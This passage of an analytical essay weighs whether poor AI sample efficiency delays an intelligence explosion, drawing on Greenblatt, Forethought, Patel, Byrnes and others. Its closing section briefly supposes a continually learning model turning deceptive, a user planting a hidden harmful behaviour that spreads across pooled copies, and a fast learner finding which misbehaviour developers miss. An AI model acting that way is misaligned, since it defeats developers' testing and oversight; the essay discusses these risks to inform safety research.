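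Reed cites two analysts, Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the past gains in intelligence per unit of computation to better data. Better data can make a model more capable without improving its learning algorithm. Recent fast progress is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that researchers will soon close the gap in sample efficiency.

### Several years of progress in one

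Greenblatt expects four or five years' worth of progress in the year after AI matches the best researchers. That would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research accelerates progress without comparable growth in hardware.

He based this forecast partly on how far improvements in algorithms have made up for limited computing power. GPT-3, which is more than six years old, took about a thousandth of the computation that Claude Mythos did. Greenblatt estimates that a company using GPT-3's computation today could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. So six and a half years of work on algorithms and data, without more computation, produced about three and a half years of overall progress. At that rate, five years of overall progress would take about nine years of such work, though Greenblatt's own rough figure is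 eight. Automated researchers would have to do all of it in one year, without whatever part of the earlier gains came from a growing supply of human expertise.

### Learning techniques that nobody has written about

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the fullest study of whether a lack of data would prevent this. It starts from a milestone called AI-human parity, which a company reaches when its AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Because the AI systems and the researchers have different strengths, together they might progress ten times as fast as the researchers alone.

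Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay parity itself. There is plenty of public code but little record of good research judgement, so companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build exercises for every part of the job. Forethought also expects AI to be much less sample-efficient than people when it reaches parity, but to make up for this by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable.

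That knowledge would soon become outdated. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invented something equally important, only a few AI-written papers would describe it at first. People can learn a new technique from a few papers, but an AI that needs more data may not be able to. AI could therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them at using older ones.

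Forethought calls the cost of overcoming this a "paradigm tax". It makes the circularity objection more specific, because AI's slow learning would hinder it most just as it began to discover something new. But a company could pay to reduce the problem. It could have AI write thousands of varied examples of a new technique in use, although models often learn less well from AI-written text alone than from a mixture that includes human writing. Researchers could also improve in-context learning, so that a model could work directly from papers describing the technique. Or the company could avoid unfamiliar techniques and lose any benefits they offered.

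A second difficulty is improving the quality of data. So far, companies have done this by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best bankers, it can't learn much more from their demonstrations. AI would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly.

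Discovering more efficient learning is harder than copying experts, but possible. Reinforcement learning already produces results that no human demonstrated, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Forethought also gives a reason to think the slowdown would be small. In many areas, companies' data is already close to the best that people can produce, and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed.

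### Slower steps that still get shorter

Forethought concludes that these difficulties would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose the first major advance takes a year and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the difficulties make every step take 50 percent longer, and if they instead get worse from step to step.

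| Months needed for each step | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lack of data | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 29 |
| Every step takes 50 percent longer | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 43 |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half at each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

In the second row, the four steps take 14 months longer, but each is still shorter than the last. In the third row, the growing difficulties exactly cancel the acceleration. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, and Forethought argues that it will but can't demonstrate it. The handicap might grow because each new technique would be further from anything people have written about, or shrink because AI that learns more efficiently needs fewer examples of each technique. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data made the explosion take more than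 twice as long.

Forethought takes a possible shortage of computing power more seriously. Progress accelerates if a number called *r* is above 1. Roughly, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. But some improvements help more in models trained with more computation and data, and the computation available would grow slowly during a software explosion. Forethought says that progress might be only half as fast if training computation stayed the same, which would halve the estimate of *r*. An *r* of 1.6 would become 0.8, and progress would slow over time. It grants that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

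Forethought fairly classes this as a shortage of computation, not of data. But premise 4 can hold even if something other than a lack of data preserves AI's weakness. If automated researchers had too few chips to test their best ideas at full scale, AI could stay inefficient for longer. In its September report, OpenAI also names computing power as a limit on its research, one that may become more important as AI removes other limits.

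### Testing a new way of learning

If automated researchers found an algorithm that learned efficiently inside a data centre, it might still fail in a hospital or a factory. Forethought responds that learning algorithms transfer well between fields, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for language, and it now also works with images and sound and can control robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, but people can also use it to learn string theory.

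Some of these examples support the claim better than others. Chess and Go are both two-player board games, and AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each, so its success at them is little evidence of whether its algorithm would work where no simulator exists.

The Transformer has spread much more widely, but it still needs a lot of data in each new field. Patel says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. An algorithm can therefore work in many fields without learning efficiently in all of them. Human learning is the best example of efficient learning that carries over from one field to another, though it is a single case.

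Reed draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which tested human learning on a wide variety of real problems. He doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two methods of continual learning was better without real problems to try them on. He thinks they would pick whichever scored higher on their own tests. He makes an exception for programming, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

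Forethought replies that companies could test for transfer directly. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then try it on tasks not used to develop it, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and the computer systems of government departments. They could add a few tasks from the physical world and keep only the methods that worked on every task. Humans can learn physics even though evolution never selected for that ability, so a company that deliberately looks for wide transfer should have an easier time.

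Reed is right that success on a fixed set of tests could mislead. A company that tries a thousand methods and keeps the highest scorer is selecting partly for luck, so it would need new tests to confirm the result. But testing a learning method takes far less data than training a model on every job. If a new method needed a hundred times fewer examples than the old one, a few dozen varied tasks would probably show it.

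His objection is stronger for learning that takes a long time. To find out whether a system can learn from six months in an office, a company has to leave the system there for six months, unless the company has a very good simulation of an office. It could test many methods at once, but each round of improvement would still take six months. AI may therefore learn efficiently within a single task well before it can keep learning throughout a career.

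### Which comes first

In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, an intelligence explosion begins before AI learns efficiently. One of its authors said in an online discussion that the scenario's AI systems start 2027 about as data-efficient as those of 2025 and end the year more data-efficient than people. The published text gives figures for compute efficiency instead, because the authors had trouble agreeing on a definition of data efficiency. A commenter thought that much depended on whether inefficient systems could design efficient successors, and was inclined to bet that they couldn't.

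*AI 2027* is a story and can't settle that bet, but its order of events is consistent with Forethought's analysis, in which AI matches human researchers while still learning much less efficiently. It also fits OpenAI's figures, which show agents taking on more research even though people still do most of the planning. This doesn't make the scenario's dates likely. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and a shortage of chips or research judgement could delay it further.

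If AI research is automated before models learn as efficiently as people, slow learning is weak evidence that there is plenty of time left. An AI company could be close to automating its research while its models still needed far more practice than a person to learn a new job. That gap might begin to close only after AI progress had already sped up.

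## What happens if sample efficiency improves later

If sample efficiency improves, it will do so in systems that already have other advantages over people. They work fast, run in large numbers, can pool what separate copies learn, and are extremely well read. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and describes continual learning as a major advantage that people still have. The compounding argument is that continual learning would make all of AI's existing advantages more valuable, so today's weakness is a reason to expect a large jump in ability later. Someone who thinks AI learns inefficiently can therefore be more worried than someone who thinks the gap has already closed.

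### Weaknesses and strengths

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and newsletter writer, thinks people pay too much attention to AI's poor sample efficiency. Commenting on *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he compared this focus to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but he thought reproducing it in machines might take $100 trillion of research. He would rather think about models built with existing technology, which he sees as certain to change people's lives.

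Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling up what works, but replied that if models can be this useful without learning as people do, models that also learned that way would be far scarier. They would still be much faster than people, train on much more data and coordinate much better.

This reply assumes that AI's existing strengths don't already substitute for efficient learning. In 2025, Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that they largely will. He called continual learning a systems problem, which companies could solve by giving models much more information about a user's work. For example, everything he had published there came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which some models could already take in at once, though he hadn't tried it. He expected the result to look indistinguishable from continual learning. If he is right, there would be no single later moment when AI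 gained the missing ability, and some of the compounding would already have happened.

Patel doubts that written information is enough. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, then sending the student away and giving written notes to another beginner. However many students follow, no set of notes would let the last one play well on the first try. The example is convincing for physical skills but less so for office work, where people can write down much more of what a new employee needs to know.

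### One model that learns every job

An AI that could learn on the job might become extremely capable without any further improvement in its learning algorithm. Patel (2025) imagines copies of one model doing different jobs throughout the economy and merging what they learn, so that a single model in effect learns every job in the world. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Unlike a software intelligence explosion, it doesn't depend on AI doing AI research.

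Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a similar view of how a superintelligence would start out. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that even a human isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagines a company producing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is eager to learn. Its copies would then learn to be programmers or doctors through trial and error.

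Patel asked whether merging their experience would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible, because companies would have a strong incentive to use such efficient workers. But he added that the world is big and its parts move at different speeds, and that countries with friendlier rules would probably grow faster. He said the overall pace was hard to predict.

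Patel himself expects diminishing returns from merging. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he supposes that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed.

That depends on how rare the important lessons are. If a lesson comes up in one deployment out of *x*, the chance that at least one of *n* copies meets it is

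1 − (1 − 1/*x*)^*n*.

A thousand copies will almost certainly encounter a lesson that comes up in one deployment in a hundred. They have only a 1 percent chance of encountering one that comes up in one deployment in 100,000, but a million copies will almost certainly encounter it. Adding copies therefore keeps exposing the AI to new rare events long after it has stopped turning up anything new in ordinary work. This may help little in consulting, but it could help a lot in running a power station, where rare events can cause most of the damage.

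Efficient learning matters a great deal here. A million copies would encounter the one-in-100,000 event only about ten times. A model that needs a thousand examples couldn't learn from those ten, however well its developer pooled them, but one that needs only two or three could, and every copy could then use what it learned. The two advantages do multiply in this case, because pooling collects the few examples that an efficient learner needs.

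### When advantages multiply

The earlier example of a skill that takes a person 2,000 hours to learn shows how much an improvement would matter. Suppose AI comes to need only as much practice as a person, instead of a thousand times as much. As before, each machine practises at human speed without a break.

| Way of learning the skill | With the thousandfold penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 instances that pool their practice | 200 hours each | 12 minutes each |
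| One instance, in a situation that exists only once | about 228 years | 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks |

Both times fall by a factor of a thousand. Where practice is plentiful, the machines could already learn the skill in about eight days, so the improvement mainly saves money. Where practice is scarce, a skill that was not feasible to learn before now takes them three months.

Advantages stop multiplying when something other than practice takes up most of the time. If a hospital needs six months to approve and install a new system, cutting its training from eight days to 12 minutes shortens the whole process by only about 4 percent. Slow physical experiments are a partial exception, because a better learner can't shorten the wait for each result but might need fewer results. In the earlier example of 20 rounds of practice with a six-month wait for each result, needing only five rounds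 would cut ten years to two and a half.

Some of AI's advantages can conflict with each other. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel points out that copies are cheap to run partly because they are identical, so a chip can fetch the model's weights from memory once and use them for thousands of conversations. He cites a rough calculation that a model like DeepSeek V3 fully uses its hardware only when producing more than 2,400 responses at once. If each user had a separately trained version, running one for a single user might take over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work.

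At that rate, hardware that could run 10,000 identical copies might run only 100 that had each learned a different job. Developers could avoid much of this reduction by storing what each copy learns in its context or in a small set of extra weights, if those can hold enough. Merging many separately trained versions back into one model is also harder than updating a single version, though Patel expects developers to solve this problem.

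### Jobs that few people do

Cheaper learning could itself expand the range of work AI does. If AI no longer needed a thousand times as much practice as a human, the cost of practising a 2,000-hour skill would fall from at least $2 million to between $2,000 and $20,000 at the prices used earlier. A company could then recover the cost of training without having dozens of similar positions to fill.

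Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of similar small tasks. Building a separate training process for each task wouldn't be worth it, and people are useful because they don't need one.

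Knoche expects AI to automate many jobs quickly even if it always needs a hundred times as much data as people. He thinks human data efficiency protects only jobs that would cost more to automate than they pay in wages and that require people to adapt to new situations faster than developers can train a model. A large improvement in sample efficiency would remove much of this protection. That could increase the risk of gradually losing control, since people in these jobs may be the ones who notice when an AI system elsewhere in the company is misbehaving.

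An efficient learner would also need far less recorded work than Forethought suggests collecting. Forethought's suggestion is to record 1,000 people for four months, which would supply about 300 years of experience. If AI could learn from recordings as efficiently as people learn by working, three people would supply a year's experience in the same four months. Skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as a human apprentice would.

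Companies might still refuse to provide the data. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay for it with its own shares, but accepts that some chief executives would rather keep running their own businesses and others might hold out for a better price. Employees may resist training their replacements, and the law may delay some uses of customer data. Even so, Forethought thinks companies in competitive industries would find it very hard to refuse once a rival had adopted AI. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in those industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

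That guess depends on AI having reached human sample efficiency by then. Forethought isn't sure that training a model from scratch will ever be that efficient, so it also counts on other methods. For example, a model might learn in context by building up "thoughts" that aren't in words, or practise on synthetic data made from a few real examples. If none of these worked well enough, withheld data would remain a serious obstacle.

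If one of them did work, refusing would be much less effective. An AI that needs a lot of data needs many companies to cooperate, while a more efficient one might need only one willing seller in each industry. Refusal would still protect knowledge that only one company has. And nobody can sell a record of something that has never happened, such as running a factory that uses a newly invented process. An efficient learner would still have to try such things for itself, although it would need fewer attempts.

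### A new kind of AI with little warning

The danger also depends on how quickly sample efficiency improves. Steven Byrnes expects the improvement to be sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, and that someone will eventually work out how to reproduce it. He thinks the resulting AI could train on about one gaming graphics card. He estimates that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, over at most about two calendar years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

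Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. The AI he imagines wouldn't learn by imitation, so it would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Most of the research would go into reaching a human level of understanding, and surpassing that level would take little more. Until late in the process, the system would look much less impressive than a language model, and few people would pay attention to it. Then its developers could immediately make it larger and faster, copy it, and combine what the copies learned.

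He argues that the transition would be slower only if some bottleneck let the new AI become impressive but kept it from superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since most known ways of saving data use more of it. Knoche expects this to continue, and thinks training an AGI will probably take more than a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card. A trained AGI might still run on one of these cards, but it probably couldn't improve itself much further there.

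If Knoche is right, only organisations with large data centres could train such a system, and governments could watch them. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to do it, which would make regulation very difficult.

In a comment on Knoche's essay, Byrnes said that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware has. Nobody has run this experiment. Success would suggest that model size explains much of why AI needs more driving practice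 than people do, though two years is still far more than 30 hours.

The effect of a later improvement in sample efficiency depends heavily on how much computation is available. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and that companies would soon be using 10^27 for a single training run. The table divides the second number by the first, then adjusts for machines that need more computation than a brain to learn the same thing.

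| Computation per lesson, compared with a brain | Human lifetimes of learning in one training run |
|---|---|
| The same | about 3,300 |
| 100 times as much | about 33 |
| 1,000 times as much | about 3 |

In the first case, Greenblatt says, companies could make vastly superhuman systems almost at once with the hardware they had. He infers that the first systems will either learn less efficiently than the best people or use more computation per lesson. Even if a system used more computation per lesson, a company could copy what it had learned. The extra computation would make the jump smaller and limit who could make it, but the compounding would still happen.

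The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but it doesn't show that people are close to building one. Critics ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes replies that people can miss simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. Researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. But he grants that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits. He also expected language models to remain research tools like Google, which is harder to believe now that OpenAI's agents complete some research tasks without help.

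### Gradual progress with sudden effects

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He thinks companies will release early versions that work badly, and that rivals will quickly copy and improve them. In December 2025 he thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes a possible path in a comment that Zvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Companies would first retrain their models every week on records of their work, then every day, and later replace this clumsy method with a better one.

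Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Patel that this looked like a limitation that would last until someone discovered a "magic trick". His example was using RL to train models to reason in writing. Such a trick can spread fast. A commenter on Knoche's essay observes that RL on tasks with checkable answers became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose suddenly in 2026. But that test measures learning within a game, and learning over months of work could improve much more slowly.

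Even steady progress could have sudden effects. If the thousandfold penalty halved every year, it would take ten years to disappear. The table shows how long one instance would need to learn the 2,000-hour skill in a situation that exists only once.

| Years of steady improvement | Time to learn the skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 228 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 8 | 11 months |
| 10 | about 12 weeks |

For the first five years, almost nobody would notice a change, because few companies would wait seven years for a system to learn one job. Over the next three years, the learning time would fall below a year, and using AI for many such jobs might become practical. A gradual improvement therefore gives people more warning only if they track how much practice AI needs, and it may still surprise those who look only at which jobs AI can do.

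### Testing a system that keeps learning

Developers usually test a model and then release it with its weights fixed, so people use the same model that was tested. With continual learning, the model would keep changing after release. Patel notes that many proposals for regulating AI rely on checks before release, which would mean little if a model changed every day as it learned from millions of work sessions. He suggests that governments that want to evaluate models should inspect them every month or quarter instead.

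Regular inspections would work better for some skills than for others. In the example above, an instance learning alone would need about 12 weeks, so inspectors who visited every quarter would have a fair chance of seeing the skill develop, but ten thousand instances pooling their practice could learn it in 12 minutes. Byrnes similarly points out that a system might fail to understand something during a test for dangerous abilities and work it out later. Inspectors would therefore need to measure how quickly a system learns unfamiliar skills, as well as what it can already do.

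Tests of a model's behaviour would also go out of date. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on methods for updating weights after release, warns that much technical research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) assumes that weights stay fixed. Patel says he knows of little research on how to stop a constantly changing model from becoming deceptive. With pooling, a user might also teach one copy a hidden harmful behaviour that then spreads to all of them.

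Companies might also have less time for testing. Patel says Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it publicly only in June. If models learned mainly from use, a rival that released a weaker model in February would gain four months of experience, so companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner.

Sutskever also favours releasing AI in stages, but for safety reasons. He thinks people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it, and he predicts that companies will become much more cautious once it begins to feel powerful. Staged release would work well if sample efficiency improved gradually in models that people were already using. If Byrnes is right that the improvement will come from a different kind of AI that nobody has released, experience with language models would be much less useful. Byrnes therefore wants researchers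 to work out how to test and control such a system before it seems relevant. Sutskever would also like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he isn't sure how to set one.

Better learning could make AI safer in some ways. A system that learns from its first mistake has fewer chances to cause a disaster than one that needs a hundred. Sutskever wonders whether the unreliable generalisation that makes AI need so much data also makes it hard to teach AI human values. If so, an advance that fixed one problem might help with the other. But a system can learn what people want without caring about it, and a fast learner could work out sooner which kinds of misbehaviour its developers fail to notice.
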